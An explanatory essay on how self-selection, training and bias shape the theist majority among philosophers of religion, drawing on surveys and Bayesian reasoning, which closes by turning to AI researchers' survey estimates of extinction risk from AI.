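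The effect of hiring by religious institutions is the easiest of these influences to put an upper limit on. If colleges employ only believers, theists could come to dominate a field that atheists were just as keen to enter. In De Cruz's survey, 30% of respondents, or about 42 people, worked at faith-based institutions. Some of these institutions were religious mainly in name, and one respondent wrote that their university did not discriminate on religious grounds when hiring. But even if all 42 were theists who owed their jobs to their faith, 43 of the other 97 respondents would still be theists. That is 44%, about three times the share among philosophers outside the field.

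## Whether specialists judge the arguments differently

If studying the philosophy of religion teaches people something about the arguments for and against God, specialists should rate those arguments differently from non-specialists who share their view on whether God exists. Without that restriction, the comparison would mostly be between theists and atheists.

De Cruz and Johan De Smedt made the narrower comparison in *How do philosophers evaluate natural theological arguments?* (2016). They asked 802 participants, some of them specialists in the philosophy of religion, to rate eight arguments for theism and eight against it. Ratings ran from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong), so the total for each set of eight could be anything from 8 to 40. Average totals differed greatly by belief:

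| | Eight arguments for theism | Eight arguments against theism |
|---|---|---|
| Theists | 25.5 | 17.7 |
| Atheists | 13.4 | 25.6 |

Theists rated the arguments for theism about 3.2 on average, barely above the midpoint of the scale, while atheists rated them 1.7, near the bottom. Atheists also gave the arguments against theism an average of about 3.2, so neither side thought its own arguments were especially good.

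The exception was the argument from evil, which holds that a good and all-powerful God would not allow the suffering that exists. Theists rated it 3.50 and atheists 3.76. Theists gave the other seven arguments against God an average of only 2.0. Their rating for the argument from evil was also higher than their average for the arguments for God.

### What specialization added

De Cruz and De Smedt reported the effect of specialization as odds ratios. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

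The cosmological argument reasons from the existence of the universe to a cause outside it. With belief held constant, specialists' odds of rating this argument favorably were 1.53 times those of non-specialists. For the argument from design, the ratio was 1.76. If half of the non-specialists with a given belief rated the design argument favorably, about 64% of the specialists with that belief would too.

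But the ratio was also 1.54 for divine hiddenness, an argument against theism. It holds that a loving God would ensure that everyone open to a relationship with God believed, and that some people who are open to one don't believe. Specialists therefore seem to think better of some arguments on both sides, which would be surprising if study simply made the case for God look stronger.

These effects are small compared with the effect of belief. By a standard conversion, an odds ratio of 1.76 is a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the ratings was about one point, specialization shifted ratings of the design argument by about 0.3 points. By comparison, theists and atheists were 1.5 points apart on the average argument for God.

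Some of the effects may be due to chance, because De Cruz and De Smedt ran about 50 tests without correcting for the number. Chance alone could produce two or three results below the usual 5% threshold. Only the result for the design argument (p = .0005) meets their stricter threshold. It is probably real, since chance would produce a result that extreme in about one of every forty sets of 50 tests.

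Specialists may rate the design argument higher because they know better versions of it. A non-specialist might think of the complexity of the eye, which evolution explains, while a specialist thinks of fine-tuning. But people who were already impressed by the argument may have been more likely to enter the field. Holding belief constant removes self-selection by belief, but not this kind.

The analysis may also hide part of the effect of training. Suppose an atheist studies the design argument, finds it convincing and becomes a theist. The analysis then compares her with other theists, who also tend to rate the argument highly, so her change of mind has little effect on the result. Few specialists seem to have become theists because of their studies, so the hidden part is probably small.

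### Bias, or belief that rests on the arguments

The large gap between theists and atheists looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports what one already thinks. In a blog post quoted in First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012), De Cruz said that her survey had at first seemed to show mainly confirmation bias, but that a closer analysis of the individual arguments persuaded her that specialization made a difference too.

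The same gap would appear even if everyone judged the arguments fairly. People who find the arguments for God strong have more reason to become theists than people who find them weak, so their beliefs would match their ratings. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish this from bias, and De Cruz later described the findings only as a correlation.

Many specialists were believers before they studied the arguments, which is some evidence that bias affects their judgments. But their earlier belief may already have rested on a simple version of an argument, such as the thought that the world must have come from somewhere. Bias also doesn't have to lead people away from the truth. Dormandy (2018) points out that some biases about religion are reliable and others are not, and it is hard to tell which are which without already knowing whether God exists.

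The survey itself also has a problem, because De Cruz's participants saw only the names of the arguments. A theist who read "the cosmological argument" may have recalled the best version and an atheist a poor one, in which case they were rating different arguments and could both have been right. Tobia (2016) set out to fix this problem in *Does religious belief infect philosophical analysis?*.

### One argument with opposite conclusions

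Tobia wrote the arguments out in full and gave each participant a pair that were nearly identical except for their conclusions. He adapted them from the modal ontological argument of the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, which reasons from the mere possibility of God to God's existence. Plantinga did not offer it as a proof and claimed only that it shows the conclusion is rational to accept. The version for God runs as follows:

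1. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
2. A being has maximal greatness if and only if, necessarily, it exists and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good.
3. It is possible that there is a being with maximal greatness.
4. Therefore there necessarily is such a being, and so there is one.

The version against God replaces the third step with the claim that possibly there is *no* such being, and concludes that there is none. Philosophers often explain this with possible worlds, the ways things could have been. A maximally great being would exist in every possible world, so if any world has one, ours does too, and if any world lacks one, no world has one. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a person grants that such a being could exist or that there could be no such being.

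Tobia recruited 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology through the blog Prosblogion in June 2013. About 68% were theists, 16% were atheists and 16% were agnostics, which left roughly ten people in each of the two smaller groups. Participants said whether each argument was valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and rated its strength from 1 to 10.

On average, theists rated the argument for God 2.43 points stronger than the argument against. Agnostics rated it 0.43 points stronger, and atheists rated it 1.20 points weaker. The differences between the groups were statistically significant, but they came almost entirely from ratings of the argument for God. Ratings of the argument against God did not differ significantly by belief.

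The strength ratings are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Anyone who thinks a maximally great being exists must accept the first argument's premise, that such a being is possible, and reject the second's. If a strong argument is one with believable premises, theists should prefer the first argument and atheists the second. Tobia considers a reply of this kind and is partly sympathetic to it, but he answers that he asked about particular arguments, not about God, and that prior belief cannot explain a difference in judgments of validity, because validity does not depend on whether the premises are true.

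Judgments of validity would be a cleaner test, but the results are less convincing. Among theists, 88% called the argument for God valid and 65% said the same of its counterpart. Atheists and agnostics each showed a gap of 10 percentage points, or about one person in a group of ten. With so few nonbelievers, the study can't establish that theists judged validity differently from everyone else.

The two arguments also differ slightly in their logic. The first assumption leads almost directly to God's existence, but the opposite conclusion also requires the principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily so. That principle follows from the first assumption in standard modal logic, though it takes several steps that a reader might miss. Tobia replies to such objections that a flaw in one argument should lower everyone's rating of it, whatever they believe. That is right, which is why a larger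 group of atheists would have been so useful.

Tobia found no sign that specialists were more even-handed. Specializing in the philosophy of religion, theology or religious studies had no significant effect on the difference in strength ratings. He acknowledged that his sample was too small to rule out that some group of specialists is immune to bias. A sample that size could also easily have missed effects as modest as those De Cruz and De Smedt found.

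### The diagnosis of partisanship

In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, Draper and Nichols (2013) argued that bias was damaging the whole field. They complained that its work was too partisan, polemical and narrow in focus, and that philosophers too often judged it by religious standards. They expected readers who knew the literature to recognize these problems, so they tried to explain them rather than prove they existed. They blamed unconscious bias and loyalty to religious groups, and rejected the common charge that most philosophers of religion are knowingly doing apologetics.

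Their evidence comes mainly from psychology. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about research on whether it deters crime, and both groups thought the studies that agreed with them were better designed. In another, on gun control and affirmative action, people who knew a lot about politics chose to read arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Well-informed participants and those with strong prior views also became the most extreme. If philosophers behave the same way, expertise could make their judgments worse.

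Draper and Nichols's view predicts that theist specialists will rate arguments against God lower than other theists do. De Cruz and De Smedt's survey can roughly test this, because most specialists are theists. With belief held constant, specialists rated the argument from divine hiddenness higher than non-specialists did, but the result did not pass the stricter threshold, so it counts only a little against Draper and Nichols. Specialists' higher ratings for the design argument are compatible with their view, because theist specialists may have produced most of that effect.

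The survey also bears on one of Draper and Nichols's examples of partisanship. A theist can consistently hold that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God but that stronger evidence outweighs it. Draper and Nichols wrote that theist philosophers almost never admit this. The theists who gave the argument from evil 3.50 out of 5 came close to admitting it, though it is easier to give a rating in a survey than to concede the point in print.

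Some critics replied that the rest of philosophy is just as biased. Draper and Nichols answered that religious philosophers have more at stake. A metaphysician can change her mind about whether objects have parts in time, as they do in space, without losing her job or her marriage. But a Christian philosopher who stops believing in God may lose a post at a religious college, and perhaps a spouse whose idea of marriage depends on shared faith. This is a plausible reason to expect more bias, but Draper and Nichols had no data comparing philosophers of religion with other philosophers. They also said they lacked the data to tell whether nonreligious specialists do any better.

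They recommended that philosophers of religion keep their distance from apologetics, whether theistic or atheistic, and put serious effort into building arguments against their own beliefs. A philosopher who only builds arguments for one side and looks for flaws in the other's will sincerely conclude that the first side has the better arguments. They also advised colleagues to rely less on religious tradition for their idea of God, and to accept a real risk of losing beliefs they cherish. They conceded that nobody had shown these remedies to work.

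### Replies to the charge

In *If analytic philosophy of religion is sick, can it be cured?*, Mizrahi (2019) accepts the diagnosis and offers another remedy. He found that only four of the 1,725 items that PhilPapers listed under arguments for theism mentioned Islam, and only one mentioned Judaism. Since considering other points of view can reduce confirmation bias, he suggests that philosophers restate familiar problems in terms of religions other than Christianity.

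One of his examples is an Islamic version of the puzzle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. The question is whether God could create many Muhammads. If so, Muhammad is not unique, and if not, God is not all-powerful. A Christian, who has no stake in Muhammad's uniqueness, might well judge this dilemma more calmly than one about Jesus. But the remedy is better suited to correcting narrowness than to correcting a bias toward theism, because Muslims and Christians agree that God exists. An exercise closer to the disputed question would have theists write the best case they can for atheism, and atheists the best case they can for theism. Mizrahi describes a similar exercise in which professors make students switch sides in a debate.

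Almeida and Thurow, in *Epistemic Partisanship*, reject the diagnosis, arguing that the same evidence should affect people differently if they start with different degrees of belief. Suppose the world's apparently pointless suffering had a probability of 0.5 if God exists and 1 if God doesn't. Someone who initially gave God's existence a probability of 0.6 should lower it to about 0.43, while someone who began at 0.9 should lower it only to about 0.82. On this view, a committed theist who treats suffering as a minor problem is reasoning correctly.

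This works less well when the evidence is stronger. Almeida and Thurow say that if the suffering had a probability of only 0.3 given that God exists, a theist who began with a credence between 0.9 and 0.95 would end at roughly 0.85. That is right for a theist who began at 0.95, but one who began at 0.9 would end at 0.73.

A more serious difficulty is that they measure evidence by how much it changes a person's degree of belief. Another measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In their first example, the ratio for God's existence is 0.5 for both theists, so the suffering halves the odds each gives to God's existence, from 1.5 to 0.75 for one and from 9 to 4.5 for the other. People who accept the same two probabilities for the suffering should agree on how strong the evidence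 is, whatever they believed beforehand.

Even if people rate arguments by how much those arguments change their beliefs, differences in starting beliefs don't explain the survey results. The table applies the same arithmetic to evidence of equal strength on each side.

| Starting probability of God | After evidence twice as probable without God | After evidence twice as probable with God |
|---|---|---|
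| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The committed theist in the last row moves further on evidence against God than on equally good evidence for God, because the theist's confidence has more room to fall than to rise. On this measure, committed theists should find arguments against God more significant, but the theists in De Cruz and De Smedt's survey generally rated them lower.

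Theists could still defend those ratings by disputing the probabilities. They may think suffering is not very surprising if God exists, because God could have reasons for permitting it. Almeida and Thurow note that adding such reasons to the claim that God exists makes the whole claim initially less probable. Whether making suffering less surprising outweighs that lower initial probability is a philosophical question, and two people could answer it differently without either being biased.

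The philosopher Tyler Dalton McNabb objected that Draper and Nichols gave little evidence and treated respectable positions as symptoms of bias. These included Reformed epistemology, which holds that belief in God can be rational without any argument, and skeptical theism, which holds that people are in no position to judge whether God has good reasons for allowing evil. McNabb said that in his experience of sharing the Gospel, people who weren't committed theists also found these views plausible. He is right that holding such a view is poor evidence of bias. Draper and Nichols's better point was that some skeptical theists are inconsistent, because they doubt anyone can tell what God would do about suffering but confidently say that God would create order and intelligent life.

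The philosopher Dean Zimmerman defended apologetics itself, which he took to include any argument for a religious doctrine. He thought it unrealistic to ask philosophers to begin with no opinion. In *Paul Draper on Dean Zimmerman*, Draper agreed that nobody can begin without one, but replied that an apologist sets out to support a fixed conclusion, much as a prosecutor does. A prosecutor may sincerely believe every argument she makes, but anyone who wants to know whether the defendant is guilty would do better to look for evidence on both sides.

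Draper did not think atheists were better placed to judge the arguments. He compared a believer to someone weighing evidence that their spouse has committed a crime, and a former believer to an ex-spouse, who may be even more biased in the other direction. He said that most nonreligious philosophers of religion are ex-Christians. De Cruz's survey of the field doesn't support that claim, since only about a third of the atheists and agnostics who responded said they had once been believers.

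## How much a self-selected consensus should count

When an outsider reads that 78% of philosophers of religion are theists, how far they should move toward theism, if at all, depends on how much of that majority self-selection produced. A useful first step is to work out how strong self-selection would have to be to produce all of it.

### The entry ratio

Suppose nobody changes their mind about God after choosing a specialty, and nobody leaves the field. The people who might enter it include *T* theists and *A* atheists. Each theist enters with probability *t* and each atheist with probability *a*. The field then has *tT* theists and *aA* atheists, so

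theists per atheist in the field = (*t*/*a*) × (*T*/*A*)

The entry ratio is *t*/*a*. To find it, divide the number of theists per atheist in the field by the number in the pool of possible entrants. With the 2020 figures, which leave out "other" answers, and with philosophers outside the field standing in for the pool, the result is

(0.78/0.22) ÷ (0.17/0.83) = 3.55 ÷ 0.205 ≈ 17

Theists would have to be about 17 times as likely as atheists to enter the field. The earlier estimate of 13 was lower because it was based on De Cruz's sample, in which about 73% began as believers, rather than on the 78% in the 2020 survey.

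The assumption about the pool is the least secure. It leaves out the people who became specialists, most of whom were theists. Including them raises the share of theists in the pool from 17% to 22% and lowers the ratio to between 12 and 13. The pool was also made up of students, who may have been more religious than established philosophers. If half of them were theists, the ratio would be only 3.5.

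The ratio also varies with the survey. De Cruz tabulated the share of theists inside and outside the field in several samples, including her own survey of 518 philosophers, *Religious disagreement* (2015). The ratios below, calculated from such figures, compare theists with everyone else, agnostics included.

| Survey | Theists among specialists | Theists among others | Entry ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
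| PhilPapers 2009 | 72.3% | 11.5% | 20 |
| De Cruz and De Smedt | 73.1% | 23.9% | 9 |
| De Cruz, 518 philosophers | 60.5% | 15.0% | 9 |
| PhilPapers 2020 | 69.5% | about 15% | 13 |

Ratios this large are believable for a choice of career. De Cruz points out that the philosophy of religion is a central subject if God exists, but matters about as much as the philosophy of music or sport if God doesn't. She thought self-selection probably caused the theist majority, because only 17.6% of her respondents reported that their religious outlook had changed substantially since graduate school.

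### What the majority is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio, the measure of evidence strength introduced earlier, can show how an outsider should respond to suspected self-selection. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose that when a field's members learn from its arguments, the chance of a 78% majority for a view is 0.6 if the view is true and 0.1 if it is false. When members instead join because of their prior sympathies, the chance is 0.6 either way, because those sympathies don't depend on whether the view is true. An outsider who can't tell which process was at work gives self-selection a probability *s*. For the outsider, the chance of seeing the majority is 0.6 if the view is true and 0.1 × (1 − *s*) + 0.6 × *s* if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second.

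| Probability of self-selection | Likelihood ratio | Someone who began at 50% ends at | Someone who began at 20% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| 20% | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% | 30% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 20% |

A 20% chance of self-selection is enough to halve the likelihood ratio. If the view is false, the chance of a majority for it is then 0.20, of which 0.12 comes from self-selection. Better training can't make up for this, because even if learning never produced a majority for a false view, the ratio could not exceed 1/*s*, which is 5 when self-selection is 20% likely and 1.25 when it is 80% likely.

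The example assumes that self-selection is equally likely whether the view is true or false, and that the outsider settles on *s* before seeing the majority. It also assumes that both processes are equally likely to produce a majority for a true view. If self-selection had a 0.9 chance of producing a majority instead of 0.6, the ratio at 20% would be 2.5 instead of 3.

In a real field both processes operate at once. An outsider who knew what the specialists believed when they entered would learn more from how their views changed than from the final percentage. Most of the theist majority seem to have held their view before they specialized, so the lower rows of the table are probably more accurate for theism. But no row has a ratio below 1, so in this example self-selection can at most make a majority worthless as evidence, not turn it into evidence for the other side.

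### Agreement without independence

The usual mathematical argument for giving more weight to agreement among dozens of trained people is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and their judgments are independent, then a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. Their majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

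Applying the theorem's assumptions to the 2009 survey gives results that are not credible. Suppose every philosopher has an independent 55% chance of being right about God. Each theist's opinion then multiplies the odds of God's existence by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each atheist's divides them by 1.22. The specialists' split of 34 theists to 9 atheists would raise the odds by a factor of about 150. The other philosophers' split of 669 atheists to 102 theists would lower them by a factor of about 10⁴⁹. Anyone who counted the specialists' opinions this way would have to count the other philosophers' opinions the same way.

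The problem is Condorcet's assumption of independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government asking its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Even if the advisers don't talk to each other, they read the same misleading bank balance sheets and rely on the same theories about credit markets, so if one is wrong the others probably are too. Dietrich and Spiekermann instead assume that the advisers' judgments are independent given everything that influences all the advisers. In their version of the theorem, a larger group still does better than a small one, but even an enormous group can be wrong.

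According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, people's judgments are independent only after one holds fixed the evidence and assumptions they share. But sometimes the shared evidence is misleading, and then most people who rely on it will be wrong, so adding more of them doesn't help. Philosophers of religion share a canon of arguments, and most also share a religion.

Self-selection can make a consensus uninformative even when no common influence has made people's judgments alike, because it determines whose judgments get counted. Suppose 40 people each thought carefully about a question alone, then joined a society open only to those who answered yes. Their judgments were independent, but all 40 would vote yes in a poll of the society, whatever the right answer was.

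In her book *Religious Disagreement* (2018), which is separate from her survey of the same name, De Cruz borrows a test from the philosopher Barnett for how much agreement should count. Barnett holds that agreement is informative to the extent that one could not have expected it beforehand. For example, a progressive worried about the end of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all data alike, learns little when her progressive friends share the worry, but she has a reason to become more confident if a conservative friend shares it.

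By that test, a Christian philosopher who defends an argument for God adds little to the case, and an atheist specialist who admits that the same argument is strong adds more.

In Barnett's other example, a student who copies an answer in a logic exam adds support for it if they check each line and would have corrected a mistake, but not if they copy blindly. Believers who specialize may resemble the student who checks. Suppose 90% of them would keep their faith through years of study if God existed, and 80% would if God didn't. Each one who kept it would then be weak evidence for God, with a likelihood ratio of 1.125. Because believers in the field share influences, their ratios can't simply be multiplied together.

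De Cruz also mentions the philosopher Dellsén's argument that frequent dissent can make a remaining consensus more trustworthy, because it suggests that people aren't just following authority. Theist philosophers disagree about a great deal, including whether God knows the future and how to understand the Trinity. That is some evidence that they don't all defer to the same authority about God. But it isn't evidence against self-selection, since people can enter the field because they believe in God and still disagree about other questions.

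### Prior commitment and prior persuasion

People can enter philosophy of religion for reasons that differ greatly in evidential value. One student enters because she grew up in a devout family and wants to understand her faith. Another enters to pursue the fine-tuning argument after finding it convincing in an introductory course. Both are theists before they specialize, but only the second student's belief is a response to the arguments.

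Her judgment is evidence that the argument is good, but a survey of specialists won't show how strong that evidence is. Suppose 1,000 undergraduates read the arguments for God. If the arguments are good, they convince 300 students, and if the arguments are bad, they convince 150. One in ten of the convinced students enters the field, and nobody else does. The field ends up with 30 members or 15, all theists in either case. The survey can't measure the proportion of readers who were convinced, because it leaves out those who went into other fields or left philosophy.

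If the entrants had come because of a religious upbringing, even the proportion in the original class would be no evidence of the quality of the arguments. Both kinds of entrant are probably common, because religious identity and philosophical interest were the reasons De Cruz's respondents gave most often. But the arguments had not necessarily persuaded the entrants who were interested in them.

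De Cruz reports the philosopher Thomas Kelly's principle that a majority opinion supports a claim only if the claim's truth is part of the best explanation of why most of the group believes it. Most Belgians believe that their country became independent in 1830 because they learned this date at school, so their judgments are far from independent. But schools teach the date because it is correct, so the consensus is still good evidence.

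To explain the consensus among philosophers of religion, we have to explain why people who entered the field were already theists. If good arguments persuaded them, the truth of theism may be part of the explanation. If they got their religion from their parents, we have to ask why their parents believed, and so on through earlier generations. A theist may think the chain ends in a genuine revelation. An atheist will disagree, and the survey can't show which of them is right.

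### Irrelevant influences

The worry that upbringing decides belief is much older than the survey. Around 1100 the Muslim theologian al-Ghazālī wrote that he had begun to doubt his inherited beliefs when he noticed that Christian children grew up to be Christians and Jewish children to be Jews. Philosophers now call causes like upbringing irrelevant influences, which Katia Vavova defines as factors that help produce a belief but have no bearing on whether it is true.

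De Cruz retells an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to do graduate work at Oxford instead of Harvard. Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those whose truth depends on the world. Harvard students mostly rejected it. Cohen believed that students at each university had heard good reasons for their view from teachers they knew and admired, which made those reasons more persuasive. He found it disturbing that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

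Cohen was describing a training effect. As with Newcomb's problem, two groups had studied a question at length and reached opposite answers. Checking whether students at departments with very different faculties reached the same view would be one way to find out whether arguments or the people around them had persuaded them.

Philosophers disagree about what someone in Cohen's position should do. Roger White compares beliefs like Cohen's to those produced by a pill that makes people believe or disbelieve a claim at random. Someone who found out they had taken the pill could keep their belief only by assuming they had been lucky. White also holds that a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim. If he is right and the Oxford and Harvard students had the same evidence, they could not both have been rational.

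Miriam Schoenfield thinks two people can sometimes respond differently to the same evidence and both be rational. On her view, learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief should sometimes lower a person's confidence in it, depending on how well it fits their other beliefs. Beliefs acquired in childhood usually fit well, because the person's other beliefs formed around them. De Cruz objects that this lets someone raised as a young-earth creationist rationally remain one, provided they never take in the science that conflicts with creationism.

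Vavova argues that people should revise a belief only when learning what influenced it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Learning that a pill had picked the belief at random would give them such a reason, but learning that it came from a religious childhood might not. De Cruz applies this to a Christian who realizes that his upbringing led him into the philosophy of religion. She concludes that self-selection alone doesn't require him to change his mind, unless it turns out that Christians are worse at philosophy.

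De Cruz worries more about how few religious views the field considers. She imagines someone who picks the best of three answers to a puzzle and then discovers that torn-out pages listed 27 more. That person should lose confidence even if they judged the three fairly. Similarly, philosophers who compare only Christianity, a generic theism and scientific naturalism may have left out the right answer. This problem applies equally to the field's atheists and theists.

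Her conclusion about self-selection seems right for the specialist, but not for an outsider. The Christian philosopher has his own reasons for believing, and learning that people like him tend to enter the field doesn't weaken those reasons. An outsider who relies on the survey has only the number of theists. Once self-selection explains that number, he loses a reason to believe in God but doesn't gain a reason to disbelieve. The philosopher shouldn't count his colleagues' agreement as much extra support either.

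### Whether to defer to philosophers of religion

Edward Feser treats the specialist majority as informed opinion. When the 2009 results came out, he argued that philosophers of religion understood the arguments for theism best, and that other philosophers were therefore too confident of atheism. He also pointed to specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy, who study thinkers such as Aquinas. They were considerably more theistic than the profession as a whole, with 29.4% theists and 41.1% atheists.

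The figures for specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy give Feser little support. Fewer than a third were theists despite their close contact with the classic arguments, and Catholics have an obvious reason to study Aquinas. The percentages are also consistent with a group of as few as 17 people. Feser suspected that most of the Renaissance specialists came to their period through an interest in early modern philosophy, and that medievalists alone would look more like philosophers of religion. He may be right, but we would expect the same result from self-selection.

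The strength of Feser's main argument depends on which row of the earlier table applies. Someone who gives God's existence a probability of 10% should move to 40% on a likelihood ratio of 6, but only to about 12% on a ratio of 1.2. His claim that philosophers who have never studied the arguments closely aren't experts on them is stronger. It reduces the weight the atheist majority should get, regardless of how much the theist majority should count.

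Other philosophers discount the specialists because they selected themselves, which is a fair kind of reason. Many philosophers who write about disagreement accept David Christensen's principle that one should judge an opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning behind one's own view. The principle allows an atheist to discount the specialists because most of them believed before they studied the question, but not because there is no God and they must therefore be poor judges. There may be exceptions, since a person who hears a friend insist that 2 + 2 = 5 can reasonably conclude that the friend is bad at arithmetic. But whether God exists is hardly that obvious.

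The discount for self-selection reduces the weight of the 78% figure but doesn't apply to the specialists' arguments, because learning about someone's childhood doesn't change how good their argument is.

A third position is that self-selection also helped produce the atheist majority among other philosophers. Reflections on What Matters, cited earlier for its claim that students find philosophy hostile to religion, also describes a feedback loop in which philosophers, who are mostly secular, design the courses that help determine which students stay and later design courses themselves. The essay also points out that most major philosophers from Plato to Leibniz were theists of some kind, and attributes the later change mainly to intellectual fashion.

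The historical argument is open to the same objection as the survey. Many of those philosophers lived where a person could lose their post or their life for open atheism, so their agreement isn't a neutral baseline either.

The claim about who enters philosophy today is more plausible, because it requires only modest self-selection. De Cruz cites two surveys of American academics. Theists made up 55.8% of respondents in one, which covered many kinds of institution, and 37% in the other, which covered elite universities. About 19% of all philosophers in the 2020 survey were theists. If philosophy drew on a group with the same share of theists as those academics, nonbelievers would have to be between 2.5 and 5.4 times as likely as theists to enter it, compared with the factor of 17 needed for the philosophy of religion. The comparison is rough, since the philosophers were not all American.

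Philosophers of religion look much less unusual when compared with the broader group of academics. 69.5% of them are theists, against 55.8% of the broader group, so their entry ratio would be 1.8. The field's apparent bias therefore depends heavily on the comparison group, and it isn't obvious which group is the right one. De Cruz suggests using the whole world's population, arguing that nobody has found a neutral way to say who is well placed to judge whether God exists. This avoids favoring academics, but it gives most of the weight to upbringing, which was al-Ghazālī's worry.

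None of this shows that self-selection explains philosophers' atheism. Philosophy courses may also persuade believers that they were wrong, as some of De Cruz's respondents said had happened to them. We can't tell how large each effect is without a record of what philosophy students believe before their first class. The third position gives good grounds for caution about the atheist majority among philosophers, but it doesn't make the theist majority among philosophers of religion stronger evidence.

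### Whether opponents see each other as equals

Deference would be easier if philosophers at least agreed about who was well placed to judge. In late 2014, De Cruz surveyed 518 philosophers, including 119 philosophers of religion. About half the sample were atheists and a quarter were theists. She asked how often they regarded a philosopher with an incompatible religious view as an epistemic peer, meaning someone in an equally good position to judge.

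The median answer was "frequently" (70–80% of cases) among philosophers of religion and "sometimes" (40–60% of cases) among the others. The difference was statistically significant but small. Specialists argue mostly with other specialists, which may fully explain the difference.

When respondents did not regard an opponent as an equal, 71.1% thought they were usually better placed themselves, and 2.4% thought the opponent was. Those answers can't all be accurate if the respondents were typical of philosophers, since one person in a dispute can be better placed only if the other is worse placed. Most respondents seem to have overrated themselves, their opponents, or both groups' ability to tell who was better placed. An outsider should be as wary when a specialist says the other side hasn't understood the arguments as when an atheist logician says there is nothing to understand.

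Among philosophers outside the field, atheists were more likely than theists and agnostics to think themselves better placed, but among specialists there was no significant difference. De Cruz suggests that atheists outside the field mostly argue about whether God exists, where they feel sure of themselves, while specialists also argue about finer points. This is possible, but the specialist group was small (105 people answered), and the measured effect was slightly larger among specialists than among other philosophers. De Cruz calls the finding tentative.

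Over half the respondents (54.1%) thought that one should generally give weight to the view of a peer who disagrees, and 23.7% thought one need not. Forty-four people would give weight to a peer's view in general but not on religious questions, while only seven would do so on religious questions but not in general. Philosophers may be less willing to follow the rule where doing so would be hardest for them. Or they may think that religious disputes involve private evidence, such as religious experience, that a peer can't share. De Cruz doubts that private evidence justifies giving a peer's view no weight, because the peer may have some too.

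### Experts as teachers

A layperson who wants an expert's help on whether God exists has to choose between rival experts without being able to check their claims, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman called the novice/expert problem. The layperson can't pick the people who know the most truths about God, because the experts disagree about which claims are true. It also isn't easy to pick those with the best evidence, since some traditions value mystical experience and others value knowledge of scripture.

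De Cruz compares several answers. Linda Zagzebski thinks a novice should treat an expert as an authority and let the expert's belief replace the novice's own reasons. She argues that the novice will be right more often this way. If a light flashes green at random 80% of the time, someone who always predicts green is right 80% of the time, while someone who tries to guess the pattern and predicts green 80% of the time is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

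We can judge a doctor by whether patients recover, but nobody has been able to check how often philosophers of religion are right about God's existence. And if the experts disagree, a novice still needs a reason to choose one of them.

Jennifer Lackey recommends treating experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh along with other evidence. The Bayesian example above treats the specialist majority this way. De Cruz thinks this approach leaves novices too free to ignore experts they should listen to, such as a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for sepsis. She proposes that novices treat an expert as a teacher, who deserves some deference but whose main job is to help them understand the reasons.

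Her model is the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides. He revered the sages of the Talmud but rejected astrology, which some of them had endorsed. He explained that they had relied on the imperfect science of their time, and told his readers not to cast their own reason behind them, "for the eyes are set in front, not in back".

In a self-selected field, learning from specialists' arguments is more useful than counting how many specialists hold each view. A believer can explain the fine-tuning argument clearly, and a student can judge the explanation without knowing why the believer took up the subject. But self-selection may still affect which arguments the student hears. In a field of mostly theists, specialists have probably spent more effort answering objections to theism than finding new ones. A student will need to seek out the atheist specialists, of whom there were nine in the 2009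 survey, to see the best case for each side.

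## How AI risk specialists' estimates differ from those of other groups

AI risk specialists give much higher estimates of the danger than most other AI researchers do. The size of the gap is harder to establish than in the philosophy of religion, where Bourget and Chalmers asked specialists and other philosophers the same question at the same time. Most surveys on AI risk have covered only one of the two groups, with different questions in different years.

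### What AI researchers in general expect

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 (about 15%) took part.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe four questions about extreme outcomes. For one, participants assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and estimated the probabilities of various long-run effects on humanity. The other three concerned human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Each participant answered one of these three, chosen at random.

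| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

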